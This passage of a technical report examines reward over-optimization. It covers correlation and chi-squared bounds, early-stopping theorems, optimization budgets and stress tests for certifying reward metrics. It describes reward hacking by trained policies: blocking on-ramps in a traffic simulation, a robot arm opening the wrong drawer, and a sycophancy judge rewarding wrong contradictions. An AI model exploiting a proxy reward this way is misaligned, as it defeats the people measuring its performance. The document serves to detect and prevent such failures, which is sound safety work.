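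They also looked for heavy tails in two open reward models, with 1.4 and 7 billion parameters. Both models' scores for 16,000 replies written by a chat model were roughly normal. Scores for random text were also roughly normal for the smaller model, but ambiguous for the larger. They then searched for the text that the larger model would score highest. The highest-scoring text they found was so improbable that producing it 1% of the time would require more than 13 nats and raise the average score by less than 0.03. This is decent evidence that the two models are light-tailed, although no search can cover more than a tiny part of the possible texts.

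Gao and colleagues nevertheless saw over-optimization with reward models of this general kind. Kwa and colleagues think the most likely explanation is dependence, meaning that outputs with large errors also tend to be bad. If so, a developer who checks for heavy tails and finds none has ruled out only the less common problem.

### A guarantee based on the correlation

Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024), in *Correlated Proxies*, found a guarantee that assumes neither normality nor independence. Let r be the correlation between metric and gold on the starting model's outputs. Let M and G be the gains in metric and gold after optimization, each in standard deviations of the starting model's scores. Then

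G ≥ (M − √((1 − r²) × χ²)) / r

The chi-squared divergence χ² averages the same probability ratios as KL divergence over the optimized model's outputs, but without taking their logarithms, and then subtracts 1. Outputs that have become vastly more likely therefore count far more than they do in KL divergence.

To prove the bound, we standardize both scores on the starting model's outputs and define the residual e = metric − r × gold. The residual has mean zero and variance 1 − r² under the starting model, and mean M − rG under the optimized model. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, changing the output distribution can shift the mean of any quantity by at most its standard deviation times √χ². So M − rG is at most √((1 − r²) × χ²), and rearranging gives the bound.

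Only r requires gold labels, and the developer can collect them before optimization begins. For best-of-n, χ² = (n−1)²/(2n−1). If the metric's scores are normally distributed, M is the expected maximum used earlier, and the table shows how far the developer can optimize before the guaranteed gain drops to zero.

| Correlation r | Largest n with a guaranteed gain | KL divergence (nats) |
|---|---|---|
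| 0.5 | 5 | 0.8 |
| 0.9 | 57 | 3.1 |
| 0.99 | about 1,000 | 5.9 |

At r = 0.5 and n = 1,000, the bound allows the gold measurement to fall by as much as 32 standard deviations. If the metric and the gold measurement were jointly normal, the gold measurement would instead rise by 1.6. The gap is so wide because the bound covers every relationship with the given correlation, including the most harmful one.

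Reinforcement learning moves the model much further from where it started. Because χ² is at least e^KL − 1, a KL divergence of 20 nats implies a χ² of at least 485 million. Even at r = 0.99, the metric would have to rise by more than 3,000 standard deviations for the bound to guarantee any gold gain. The bound is therefore useful as a guarantee mainly for light selection among outputs.

Laidlaw and colleagues mainly use it to design a training penalty. They compared penalties in simulations of traffic control, pandemic policy and insulin dosing, in a small grid world, and in training a language model on a reward model. In all five, training on the metric alone left the gold score far below its starting level, while adding a suitable penalty on divergence raised it above that level. For the language model, the gold score fell from 16.4 to 9.2 with no penalty, but rose to 16.8 with the usual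 KL penalty and 16.9 with a chi-squared one. In each case they tried several penalty strengths and reported the one with the best gold score, so a developer without gold labels might not do as well.

### Why optimized outputs need their own check

In all five of those environments, the metric correlated with gold on the starting model's behaviour, but the correlation broke down under optimization. In the traffic simulation, the metric was average speed and the gold measurement was total commute time. With ordinary driving, faster traffic means shorter commutes. The trained policy used its cars to block the on-ramps, so traffic on the highway moved freely but drivers on the ramps never arrived. Human drivers almost never block on-ramps, so this behaviour had almost no effect on the original correlation.

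A rare exploit can have little effect on the correlation. Suppose 999 in 1,000 outputs follow the jointly normal pattern with a correlation of 0.9, and the remaining one has a metric score of 5 and a gold score of −3. The exploit lowers the overall correlation only to 0.87. Best-of-100 still gives an expected gold gain of about 1.8, because the exploit is usually absent. At n = 1,000, the exploit appears 63% of the time and is always selected when it does, so the expected gain becomes a loss of about 0.8. The metric with a correlation of 0.5 in the opening example would have given a gain of 1.6 at the same n. If the developer labels 300 outputs from the starting model, there is a 74% chance that none of them is the exploit.

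The developer should therefore include outputs produced under optimization, such as the winners of best-of-1,000, but should not apply the original threshold to those winners alone. Their metric scores are all high, and this narrow range weakens the correlation with the gold measurement even if nothing is wrong with the metric. In the jointly normal case with r = 0.5, the winners of best-of-1,000 are much better than ordinary outputs, but the correlation among them is only about 0.2, so applying a threshold of 0.5 would rule out a metric that works as intended.

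Two other quantities don't have this defect: the average gold score of the winners compared with that of ordinary outputs, and the slope, which is how much the gold score rises for each extra point on the metric. When the metric and gold scores are jointly normal, selecting on the metric leaves the slope unchanged, so a slope that flattens or turns negative among the winners is a real warning.

For an agent that takes many steps, the developer should also compare the metric and the gold measurement on whole episodes, not just individual actions. In the insulin simulation, a policy that gave only slightly less insulin than the original at each moment still drove patients' glucose far outside the healthy range.

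### What accuracy on a fixed test set predicts

Reward-model benchmarks instead measure agreement by accuracy, which is the share of answer pairs that a model ranks the same way people did.

In *Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation*, Wen, Lou and colleagues (2024) tested whether a metric's accuracy predicts the result of optimizing against it. They trained ten reward models on the same preference data, randomly flipping a different share of the labels for each. Each model served in turn as the gold measurement, with the other nine as metrics, which gave 90 pairings. They then optimized Llama-3-8B against each metric and compared the gain in gold score with the gain from optimizing against the gold model directly. The rank correlation between accuracy and this relative gain was 0.75 for best-of-n and 0.61 for reinforcement learning. Metrics with similar accuracy could lead to quite different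 gold scores.

Those correlations may overstate how good a predictor accuracy is. Randomly flipped labels make a reward model noisier, but they don't teach it to systematically prefer one kind of bad answer, the failure a safety developer has most reason to fear.

How well accuracy predicted results also depended on which answers the test pairs compared. Wen and colleagues sorted answers by gold score and built test pairs from different parts of the range. Accuracy predicted best-of-n results best when the pairs compared middling answers with poor ones, while for reinforcement learning, which optimizes harder, the best pairs compared top answers with middling ones. On safety prompts, the rank correlation between accuracy and results was 0.69 under best-of-n but 0.53 under reinforcement learning. They recommend spending a fixed labelling budget on more answers to each prompt.

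Accuracy also doesn't measure how far apart the scores are. Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025) proved in *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* that training is slow if a metric gives nearly equal scores to the outputs a model is likely to produce, even if it ranks them perfectly. To demonstrate this, they compressed the gold scores without changing their order. A 2.8-billion-parameter model trained on the compressed scores, which were still perfectly accurate, improved more slowly than models trained on metrics that ranked only about two thirds of the model's own output pairs correctly.

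Slowness doesn't make a metric dangerous, so this finding mostly affects whether a metric is worth certifying. In a related result that does bear on safety, the reward model with the highest accuracy on answers from a standard dataset (76%) had the lowest accuracy on answers from the model in training (59%). Training on metrics with this profile worked poorly and tended to cause over-optimization. Razin and colleagues also found that the best reward model for one language model was often not the best for another, so a certificate based on agreement shouldn't carry over to a new starting model without a fresh check.

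Kim and colleagues (2025) evaluated reward models by how well they hold up under over-optimization. *CriticHack* (Luo, Xu and colleagues, 2026) cites that work and the study by Wen and colleagues as evidence that accuracy on a fixed set is an imperfect guide.

### A failure that grows along with success

Luo and colleagues then showed that good agreement and a rising gold score can still hide a growing failure. They trained a simulated robot arm to open the middle drawer of a cabinet. The metric was Robometer, a published reward model that takes eight camera frames and an instruction and estimates the probability that the robot has succeeded. The gold measurement used the simulator's record of where every object ended up to classify each attempt as a success, a wrong-object failure (the robot opened the upper drawer) or another failure.

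Before training, the robot succeeded in 17.2% of attempts and opened the wrong drawer, a wrong-object failure, in 14.1%. Five training runs against the reward model Robometer raised success by an average of 10.2 percentage points and wrong-object failures by 10.9. Five control runs, which rewarded the robot for how far the middle drawer actually opened, raised success by 13.9 points. Their 1.6-point increase in wrong-object failures was too small to distinguish from zero. Since only the reward differed, the reward caused the extra failures. A second reward model, RoboReward-8B, had the same effect. On a physical robot, the policies trained against Robometer opened the wrong drawer in 24% of trials, compared with 8% for the starting policy and 10% for the controls.

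A developer who followed only the success rate would have seen steady improvement and no peak in the gold measurement. The usual check on the metric would also have reassured them. Luo and colleagues measured agreement by AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen success scores higher than a randomly chosen failure. Robometer's AUROC on the starting policy's attempts was .850, but against wrong-object failures alone it was .539, barely above the .5 expected by chance.

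The overall figure is an average weighted by how common each failure is. Of the 424 failures, 72 were wrong-object failures and 352 were other failures, mostly attempts that achieved little. Robometer's AUROC against the other failures was .914, so the total is

(72/424) × .539 + (352/424) × .914 = .850

Even if every wrong-object failure had outscored every success, the overall AUROC would still have been .76.

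### Predicting the growth before training

Luo and colleagues explain which outcomes become more common by starting from the known solution to training with a KL penalty of strength β. The ideal trained policy multiplies each attempt's original probability by e^(score/β), then rescales so that the probabilities add up to 1. When the penalty is strong, this factor is close to 1 + score/β. An outcome therefore becomes more common if its average score is above the average for all attempts, and less common if it is below. In the drawer task, successes averaged .64 and wrong-object failures .61, compared with .32 for all attempts, so training would make both more common.

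According to Luo and colleagues, Shapira and colleagues (2026) had derived the same condition for sycophancy. Suppose a chatbot's replies fall into three classes, with no variation within each class. Half of the replies cave in to the user and score 30 from the judge, 45% are good and score 80, and 5% wrongly contradict the user and score 90. The table shows the formula applied to this example.

| KL divergence (nats) | Caves in | Good reply | Wrongly contradicts |
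|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 45% | 5% |
| 0.45 | 7% | 78% | 14% |
| 1.1 | 0% | 55% | 45% |

At 0.45 nats the share of good replies has risen by more than 30 percentage points, and wrong contradictions have nearly tripled. By 1.1 nats the contradictions are replacing good replies, which causes the familiar fall in the gold measurement. Luo and colleagues also saw this in some drawer experiments with a more restricted training method, where wrong-object failures took over and success fell. Of the 16 highest-scoring attempts in one set of nearly 21,000, 13 were wrong-object failures.

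The resulting check needs no training. The developer runs the starting policy, labels each attempt by outcome, scores all the attempts with the metric, and flags the metric if a class of failure scores higher than the outcomes it would replace. In the drawer task, a wrong-object failure can replace any other attempt, so its score is compared with the overall average. A second task was to stack a red cube on a block beside a decoy cube. The starting policy chose a cube by its position, so stacking the decoy mainly replaced stacking the target, and its score was compared with that of successes. The check required between 120 and 512 labelled attempts, while a single training run used 5,040.

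| Task and condition | Reward | Prediction for wrong-object failures | Rate before → after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drawer | Robometer | growth (made after training) | 14% → 25% |
| Drawer | RoboReward-8B | growth | 14% → 26% |
| Drawer | Robometer's published recipe | growth | 14% → 25% |
| Drawer, policy already trained on learned rewards | Robometer | growth (made after training) | 17% → 20% |
| Drawer | Corrected Robometer | no growth | 14% → 16% |
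| Stacking, target in first position | Robometer | growth | 20% → 69% |
| Stacking, target in second position | Robometer | no growth | 18% → 0% |
| Stacking, first position, two decoy colours | Robometer | no growth | 18% → 0% |
| Stacking, target in first position | Corrected Robometer | no growth | 20% → 0% |

Luo and colleagues judged each of the nine predictions against control runs with a true reward, and all nine held. The rise from 14% to 16% counts as no growth because the controls rose by the same amount. The stacking results are the most convincing because just swapping the positions of the two cubes changed both the prediction and the outcome.

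Nine correct predictions are a short record, and all of them come from two tasks with the same robot. The four cases in which the check cleared a metric are the important ones for certification. Four successes out of four are compatible, at 95% confidence, with a check that is wrong about half the time when it clears a metric. The formula is also only approximate for full training, which can create behaviour that the starting policy never showed.

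The corrected version of Robometer shows how a developer can fix a metric that a stress test has flagged. After each attempt, the simulator puts every object that the instruction doesn't name back in its original place and renders the frames again, and Robometer scores the new frames. Opening the wrong drawer then earns no credit. On the drawer task, training on these scores raised success by 14.1 points, about as much as training on the true reward did. The method needs a simulator, and there is no obvious equivalent for the sycophancy judge.

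### What an agreement requirement should specify

A threshold for r alone is a reasonable first screen, because it rejects metrics that would bring too little improvement to be worth certifying. To protect against harm, the requirement must also state which outputs the developer compares. For the sycophancy judge, these should include ordinary replies from the chatbot the team intends to train, and replies optimized by the team's planned method as hard as the proposed budget allows. The optimized replies should have a higher average gold score than the ordinary ones, with no sign that the slope has turned negative.

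Experts should also record whether each bad reply caves in, wrongly contradicts the user or dodges the question. The developer would then compare the judge's average score for each of these failure classes with the scores of the replies that class could replace. A class that makes up 5% of replies barely affects an overall correlation, so it needs its own result. Any class that the check flags should block the certificate until someone changes the metric.

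The part of the score range where agreement matters depends on how strongly the metric is optimized. Light best-of-n selection needs a judge that can distinguish middling replies from poor ones, but in reinforcement learning the judge has to distinguish the best replies from those that only score well, so most of the gold labels should go to replies near the top of the judge's scale.

Nobody can list every failure class in advance. Luo and colleagues knew to look for attempts on the wrong drawer because other researchers had already reported reward models that scored such attempts highly. With a new metric, the experts can read the replies that the judge scores highest after heavy selection and define the failure classes from what they find.

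## Can a bound on the metric's error say when to stop?

Agreement checks cover only labelled outputs. If a developer could bound the metric's error across everything the model might do, it could calculate a stopping point from the metric's own scores, with no gold labels during training. Karwowski, Bai and colleagues (2023) proved a theorem of this kind in *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning*, for environments with finitely many states (the situations an agent can be in) and actions.

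### Policies as points, rewards as directions

Karwowski and colleagues describe a policy by its occupancy measure, a list of how often it takes each action in each state, with later steps counting for less. The policy's expected total reward is the sum of each frequency times the reward for that action in that state. Each policy is therefore a point in space, and each reward function gives the direction in which total reward rises fastest. The points for all possible policies fill a shape with flat sides, and its corners are policies that never randomize.

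The metric's error is the angle θ between the directions of the proxy reward and the true reward, after removing any part of either reward that a change of policy can't affect. At 0° the two rewards rank all policies identically, and at 90° they are unrelated.

The sycophancy judge gives an example in two dimensions. Suppose half of the chatbot's users are wrong about something and half are right, and each reply either contradicts the user or agrees. Let x be the probability of contradicting a user who is wrong, and y the probability of contradicting one who is right. Each policy is then a point (x, y) in a square. The judge rewards contradiction even when the user is right, so its average score is 30x + 10y, while the true reward is 30x − 10y. The cosine of the angle between their coefficient vectors is (900 − 100)/1,000 = 0.8, so θ is 36.9°.

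Training starts in the middle of the square and follows the judge's direction, raising x three times as fast as y. x reaches 1 at the edge of the square, and from there training can only raise y.

| Policy | x | y | Judge's score | True reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 0.5 | 0.5 | 20 | 10 |
| At the wall | 1 | 0.67 | 36.7 | 23.3 |
| End of training | 1 | 1 | 40 | 20 |

The true reward rises until the path turns at the wall, then falls. In larger problems the path hits many walls. Karwowski and colleagues proved that if training always takes the steepest route, the angle between the path and the proxy's direction never shrinks. This is why more optimization pressure makes a fall in the true reward more likely.

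### The stopping condition

Let α be the angle between the next training step and the proxy's direction, and suppose the true reward is within an angle θ of the proxy, where θ is at most 90°. The angle between the step and the true reward can be as large as α + θ, but no larger. A step lowers a reward if the angle between them is more than 90°, so the next step could lower the true reward if and only if α + θ > 90°.

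In terms that a developer can calculate, training should stop at the first policy i for which

(J(i+1) − J(i)) / ‖η(i+1) − η(i)‖ < sin θ × ‖R‖

Here J is the policy's expected total on the proxy, η is its occupancy measure, and ‖R‖ is the length of the proxy's reward vector after the removal described above. The left side is the proxy gain per unit of distance moved. If this gain keeps shrinking during the run, every later step also fails the test, so the rule stops at the last point where the guarantee holds. If it doesn't, the rule may stop too early, but the true reward still never falls. (The paper's pseudocode has the inequality the wrong way round.)

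In the example, ‖R‖ is √1,000, or 31.6, and sin θ is 0.6, so the threshold is 19. The first stretch gains 31.6 points per unit of distance. The stretch along the wall gains only 10, so the rule stops at the wall, where the true reward peaks.

A developer who thought θ was at most 15° would have used a threshold of 8.2 and trained to the end. Karwowski and colleagues acknowledge that if the assumed limit is too small, the rule may give no protection.

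A correct limit can also stop training too early. The same 36.9° allows a true reward of 18x + 26y, under which challenging users who are right is worthwhile, perhaps because it makes them check their reasoning. Stopping at the wall would then give up 8.7 of the 22 points that full training would gain. Only a quarter of the directions within 36.9° of the judge's give a true reward that falls along the wall, but the rule stops training because of them.

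### How much reward early stopping gives up

Karwowski and colleagues tested the rule in small simulated environments: grids of up to 14 by 14 squares, grids with a cliff that the agent may slip over, randomly generated environments with up to 512 states, and branching trees. In each, they drew two reward functions at random, used one as the true reward, and blended the two in different proportions to make ten proxies. They then optimized each proxy at increasing pressure, which they set in two ways.

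The true reward rose and then fell in 19.3% of 30,400 runs. That percentage is weak evidence of how often real safety metrics fail, because a real metric's errors don't come from random draws. With early stopping, the true reward never fell. But the experimenters could calculate θ for the stopping rule because they had generated both rewards, an advantage no developer would have.

The table shows how much true reward the rule gave up. Ranges cover the two methods.

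| Environment | Average loss | Median loss | A quarter of runs lost more than |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cliff | 44% | 42–44% | 71–72% |
| Grid, rewards built around a path | 41% | 36–37% | 68–70% |
| Grid, other rewards | 29–31% | 21–22% | 46–54% |
| Tree | 20–21% | 9–10% | 36–39% |
| Random | 10% | 0.1% | 14–15% |

The loss was smaller when θ was small. Closer proxies were also safer without the rule, since the true reward tended to peak later and fall less.

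To compare the reward that early stopping loses with the reward it saves, Karwowski and colleagues fitted a straight line to the runs in which over-optimization occurred. On that line, early stopping loses about 39% of the reward when the fall it prevents is negligible, and loses nothing on balance when that fall is about 21% of the possible range. The fit is loose, but falls that large were unusual. In follow-up experiments on random environments, the average fall, counting runs without one, was about 3% or less. The rule therefore suits a developer for whom a false certificate is far worse than a false refusal, and Karwowski and colleagues recommend it for cases where avoiding over-optimization is essential.

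### Small average error, large regret

The theorem requires a bound on the error over all states and actions, but a developer usually has only an average error on some set of outputs. *The Perils of Optimizing Learned Reward Functions* (Fluri et al.) shows that a reward model can have a small average error on its training distribution and still lead to large regret, which is the gap in true reward between the best possible policy and the one that optimization produces.

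The cause is a rare exploit, like the one that barely lowered the correlation in the earlier example. Suppose the sycophancy judge scores 999 replies in 1,000 correctly and gives the other 100 points when it deserves 0. Its average error is 0.1 points. But a chatbot fully optimized against the judge gives that reply every time. If the best honest reply deserves 95 points, the regret is 95 points.

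A small average error does ensure small regret if the tested distribution covers every possible reply well enough. Let ε be the average absolute error and p_min the probability of the least likely reply. Optimization can multiply a reply's probability by at most 1/p_min, and the judge may be wrong about both the reply it picks and the better one it passes over, so

regret ≤ 2ε / p_min

The average error therefore has to be small compared with the probability of the rarest reply, which is not achievable for a language model. With 50,000 possible tokens (word fragments) at each position, there are about 10^470 replies of 100 tokens, so the rarest has a probability of at most 10^−470. *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (2026) reaches a similar conclusion in its own formal model, where a capable enough optimizer does catastrophic harm with a proxy unless the proxy carries an astronomical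 amount of information about the true reward. In that model, a suitable proxy can still help an agent with limited capabilities.

Regularization, meaning any limit on how far training may move the model, relaxes the requirement. If no reply becomes more than c times as likely as before, the average error grows at most c-fold, so

gold gain ≥ metric gain − (c + 1) × ε

Best-of-n satisfies this with c = n. With an average error of 0.1 points and n = 64, any rise of more than 6.5 points in the judge's score guarantees that the gold score has risen too. With a more realistic average error of 5 points, the guarantee would require a rise of more than 325 points, which is impossible on a 100-point scale.

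A KL penalty protects less well, because it still lets individual replies become much more likely. In the example, best-of-64 has a KL divergence of 3.2 nats and picks the bad reply about 6% of the time, while reinforcement learning could raise the same reply from 0.1% to 50% with 2.8 nats. A developer who relies on a small average error should therefore limit how much more likely any single reply can become, or at least use the chi-squared divergence instead of KL.

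Readers raised the same problem in comments on a blog post, also called *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning*, that introduces the early-stopping theorem. John Wentworth argued that Goodhart's law is about generalization, not approximation. When the British paid for dead snakes, people began to farm snakes, and after that the number of dead snakes didn't even roughly measure success. One of the paper's authors replied that θ weights every combination of state and action equally, including those that hardly ever occur. Two rewards can therefore agree closely on ordinary behaviour and still be far apart in angle. The theorem covers snake farms only if the developer's limit on θ already allows for them.

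### Could a stress test supply θ?

Karwowski and colleagues suggest estimating θ from expert judgments of the true reward, even in large environments. For a chatbot answering a single question, cos θ is the correlation between metric and gold over all possible replies, weighted equally. Nearly all of those replies are gibberish, so although experts could label random strings of tokens, the estimate would mostly measure how the judge ranks nonsense.

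Knowing θ exactly wouldn't help much either. Suppose a chatbot could give a million different replies to a question but only gives 100 of them, and the judge's scores vary as much among the 100 as among the million. Training shifts probability among the 100, so cos α is at most √(100/1,000,000), or 0.01. The rule then allows no training at all unless θ is below 0.6°, which requires a correlation of 0.99995 over all million replies. A real chatbot uses a far smaller share of its possible replies. One commenter on *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning* guessed that the rule would stop training too early to be useful, which looks right for language models.

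The obvious fix is to weight replies by how often the starting model gives them. A stress test can then estimate the correlation under this weighting from labelled samples. Distance becomes the square root of the chi-squared divergence, and for a single jump from the starting model, the stopping point is where the correlation-based guarantee of Laidlaw and colleagues reaches zero. This makes the error measurable, but the guarantee is useful only for light optimization.

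Liu, Sun and Zheng (2026), in *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies*, sharpened that guarantee. They worked out the worst true reward that has a given correlation r with the proxy and trained against it. In the earlier notation, where M and G are the metric and gold gains in standard deviations, their bound is

G ≥ r × M − √((1 − r²) × (χ² − M²))

For best-of-10 with r = 0.9 and normally distributed metric scores, the new bound guarantees a gain of 0.78 standard deviations, up from 0.71. But both bounds reach zero at the same point, so the new one doesn't justify any more optimization. It also doesn't cover behaviour that the starting policy never shows.

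The correlation, r, is still a guess. Liu and colleagues write that there is no principled way to choose it, so they trained at several values and kept the one with the best worst-case result. In their language-model test, which used a 70-million-parameter model as the proxy and an 8-billion-parameter model as the gold measurement, that value was 0.4. A value chosen this way is a training setting, so a developer can't cite it in a certificate as a measured limit on error.

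*Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Regret Optimization for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Wang, Liu and Blanchet, 2026) assumes that the proxy's scores for the replies to each prompt are wrong by a total of at most δ. When the model was trained to maximize the lowest true reward that δ allows, the gold score peaked at only 0.79, compared with 1.20 and 1.27 for two standard algorithms (PPO and GRPO) without this protection. The peak rose to 1.43 when the model was trained to minimize the worst-case regret instead, so that it gives up less reward when the proxy is roughly right. The best version uses the KL divergence to adjust δ during training, so δ is also a training setting. *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Ono, Ackermann and Nishimori, 2026) calculates, for each output, the smallest change in the reward model that would reverse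 the direction of the update, instead of setting a global limit.

A developer might settle for a sampled distance between metric and gold, but has little reason to rely on one when training a language model, because nobody seems to have shown that it predicts the result. The survey *Reward Models in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes one such distance, EPIC, which removes differences that can't affect the best policy and then correlates what is left. A small EPIC distance limits the difference in performance between the policies that the two rewards produce. But a distance estimated from samples reflects only the behaviour in those samples, and it can't reveal errors in the gold measurement. In *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* (2026), for example, scripted robots that hopped backwards or rocked in place scored highly on a benchmark's own rewards for walking and crawling.

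Karwowski and colleagues also sketch a way to use their rule without fixing θ in advance. Training runs until the next step could do harm, then pauses while the developer collects enough gold data to improve the proxy and lower the limit on θ. The proof assumes that each round of data yields a valid new limit, so the developer still needs a way to establish one.

The left side of the stopping condition is easier to use. A developer can track the metric's gain per unit of distance without gold labels, using the square root of the KL divergence as a rough measure of distance. If a stress test goes past the gold peak, the developer can note this ratio at the peak and stop real runs while it is still comfortably higher. This rule would have no worst-case guarantee, and nobody seems to have checked whether the ratio at the peak stays the same between runs.

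## How large an optimization budget can be approved in advance?

A developer who can't bound the metric's error can still approve a fixed amount of training on it. The developer estimates the gold peak from stress tests, subtracts a safety margin, and forbids any real run from exceeding the resulting optimization budget. Nobody has to label anything during the run, and an auditor can check the training log to confirm that the team stayed within the budget.

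A fixed budget stops healthy runs along with bad ones. *EvalStop* (2026) simulated a training platform on which some runs exploited their reward and others didn't. It compared checks on downstream performance with two simple methods, one of which stopped every run at a fixed point in its progress. Each simple method either halted far too many healthy runs or caught only half as many bad ones as the checks did. A budget based on stress tests should do better because it uses evidence about the particular metric.

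### What a safety margin costs

On the reinforcement learning curve d(α − β log d), let k be the budget divided by the KL divergence at the peak. The share of the best possible gold gain that training keeps is then

share = √k × (1 − ½ log k)

The coefficients α and β cancel, so the shares are the same for every metric that follows the formula. For best-of-n, where the curve is d(α − βd), the share is √k × (2 − √k).

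| Training stops at | KL in the worked example (nats) | Gain kept, reinforcement learning | Gain kept, best-of-n formula |
|---|---|---|---|
| a quarter of the peak KL | 5 | 85% | 75% |
| half the peak KL | 10 | 95% | 91% |
| the peak | 20 | 100% | 100% |
| twice the peak KL | 40 | 92% | 83% |
| four times the peak KL | 80 | 61% | 0% |

In the worked example, with α = 1 and β = 0.4, the estimated peak is at 20 nats. Stopping at half that, 10 nats, loses little if the estimate is right and saves much more if it is far too high. If the peak really is at 20 nats, stopping at 10 gives up 5% of the peak gain. If it is at 5 nats, stopping at 10 keeps 92% of the peak gain, while training to 20 keeps 61%.

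Stopping before the peak gives up little gold performance because the curve is flat near its top. If gold performance instead rose in proportion to the KL divergence and then collapsed, stopping halfway to the peak would give up half of the gain, though it would also prevent a much larger loss. If gold performance fell at first and recovered later, a small budget could end training before the recovery.

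Some metrics leave no room for a margin. *Whether or Where?* (Gui, Shao and colleagues, 2026) tested 13 reward models on public pools of answers. Eurus-RM-7B's choices among computer programs were most often correct at n = 2. Three other reward models did harm at any n above 1, so their right budget is zero. A margin also doesn't protect against a failure that grows from the first step, as the wrong-drawer failures did in the robot experiments.

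### How far below the estimate to stop

Stopping at a lower confidence limit on the peak makes the margin wider when the estimate is less certain. Always stopping at half the estimated peak ignores that uncertainty. A developer with ten carefully labelled stress tests would give up more gain than necessary, while a developer with one noisy test might have no real margin.

The peak is at a KL divergence of exp(2(α/β − 1)). If the estimate of α/β has a standard error of s, the logarithm of the peak has a standard error of 2s. The one-sided 95% lower limit is the estimated peak multiplied by exp(−3.29s). For an estimated peak of 20 nats, this limit gives the following budgets.

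| Standard error of α/β | Budget (nats) | Gain kept if the peak is at 20 nats |
|---|---|---|
| 3% | 15.7 | 99% |
| 10% | 8.8 | 94% |
| 20% | 3.9 | 80% |

Half the peak is the right budget only if the standard error happens to be about 8%.

The developer can refit the curve a thousand times, each time to a random resample of the test runs and prompts, and take the fifth percentile of the resulting peaks. The resampling should use whole runs, because the peak can move from one run to the next even if the labels are perfect. A developer for whom a false certificate is 50 times as bad as a false refusal might use the second percentile instead, to match the 2% threshold for that ratio. With a 10% standard error, this lowers the budget from 8.8 to about 7.2 nats. Neither percentile allows for a wrong formula, or for a real run that differs from the tests.

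*Conformal Thinking* (2026) gives some evidence for confidence limits from the related problem of deciding when to cut off a model's reasoning to save computation. It set the cut-off from 50 validation samples, measured the error rate on unseen ones, and repeated this for 40 random splits of the data. Cut-offs that included a confidence correction kept the error rate below the target. Cut-offs from ordinary cross-validation met the target on average, but many individual runs exceeded it. A developer who certifies a metric once needs that one budget to be safe, so a rule that is right only on average isn't enough. The same objection applies to *Conformal Policy Control* (2026), which calibrates a parameter that directly controls an agent's policy but guarantees the level of risk only in expectation.

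The developer can also raise the budget in steps. They list budgets in advance, such as 2, 4, 8 and 16 nats, and test each in order for evidence that gold performance stays above an agreed level. The procedure ends at the first failure, and the last budget that passed becomes the limit. *When Can Conformal Risk Control Certify LLM Outputs?* (2026) uses this kind of fixed sequence to set thresholds for a model's outputs. Each test can use the full 5% error rate, with no correction for the number of tests, because the developer can approve a harmful budget only by first wrongly passing the earliest harmful one on the list. Testing all four budgets regardless of the results would require an error rate of 1.25% for each. The guarantee holds even if risk doesn't rise steadily with the budget.

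### The unit of the budget

KL divergence is the best general unit for the budget because it applies to any training method, but a limit in nats has several weaknesses. A reply's divergence is summed over its tokens, so the same change per token uses the budget ten times as fast when replies are ten times as long. Teams often average the divergence over prompts, and an average of 10 nats could mean 100 nats on a tenth of the prompts and none on the rest. If the metric's errors are heavy-tailed, a KL limit can fail to give any protection.

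*Generalisation of RLHF under Reward Shift and Clipped KL Regularisation* (2026) analyses training in which the team estimates KL from samples and caps each log-probability ratio. A capped estimate gives too little weight to replies that have become far more likely, which are the ones most likely to be exploits. A certificate should therefore require an uncapped KL estimate.

A budget based on one starting model is also at best a guess for another, because the same number of nats can affect the two models differently. In *Failure Modes of Maximum Entropy RLHF* (2025), researchers trained Pythia language models of three sizes without a constraint to keep them near their starting points. The models with 1 and 6.9 billion parameters showed no immediate collapse as KL grew, but the one with 2.8 billion over-optimized severely at similar KL values.

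A limit on training steps is the easiest to enforce, but the effect of a step depends on the learning rate, the batch size and the scale of the reward. Higher learning rates made the 2.8-billion-parameter Pythia model over-optimize so quickly that the researchers used only very low ones. In reinforcement learning, KL also grows roughly with the square of the number of steps. On the worked curve, a run twice as long as the one that reaches the peak therefore has about four times the KL and keeps only 61% of the peak gain.

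For best-of-n, the number of candidates is exact and easy to record, but it covers only one round of selection. Suppose a team trains the chatbot on the winners of best-of-16 until it reproduces their distribution, then repeats the process twice. Although n never exceeds 16, the result is equivalent to a single round of best-of-4,096, and the KL divergence is 7.3 nats instead of the 1.8 from one round of best-of-16.

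None of these units counts how many methods the team tried. Suppose a developer stress-tests 20 versions of a metric, all with a true peak at 20 nats, and estimates α/β for each with a standard error of 10%. The highest of the 20 estimates will typically be about 19% too high, which puts the apparent peak at 51 nats. Even the 95% lower limit for that version, about 22 nats, is beyond the true peak, so choosing the highest estimate has eliminated the safety margin. The developer can fix this by running a fresh stress test on the chosen version and setting the budget from the new results alone. However, the number of methods is a poor unit by itself, because trying 20 small variations on one method is a much narrower search than trying 20 unrelated methods.

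### How much optimization the metric's training data can support

The methods so far treat the metric as finished. If the metric is a reward model, the number of comparisons in its training data also limits how much optimization is worthwhile. Aouad and colleagues derived this limit in a simplified model.

Every possible response has a gold score, drawn independently from a normal distribution with standard deviation σ. Each response is a suitable answer to a given prompt with probability p. The developer has M comparisons, each recording which of two responses is better, and may move the policy at most K nats from a starting policy that chooses without knowing the gold scores. No policy can then achieve an average gold gain above

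σ × √(2 × min(K, log(1 + 2pM)))

The proof gives two upper bounds on the gain. The first uses the fact that the gold score of the starting policy's choice is normally distributed, or equal to the average when no response suits the prompt. By a standard inequality, moving the policy by K nats can raise the mean of this score by at most K/t + tσ²/2 for any positive t. Minimizing over t gives σ√(2K). The second bound does not depend on K. M comparisons involve at most 2M responses, of which about 2pM suit a given prompt, and the data contain no information about any other response. Even a perfect choice can therefore score no higher than the best of about 2pM normal scores, which is at most about σ√(2 log(2pM)) above average.

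To show that a policy can come close, Aouad and colleagues use the M comparisons to compare every pair among √(2M) responses, which ranks them completely. The policy draws about e^K suitable responses from this set and picks the highest-ranked one. Its gain follows the same formula, with log(p√(2M)) as the data term. If the comparisons are noisy, ranking responses by how often they win gives the same result once there are enough comparisons.

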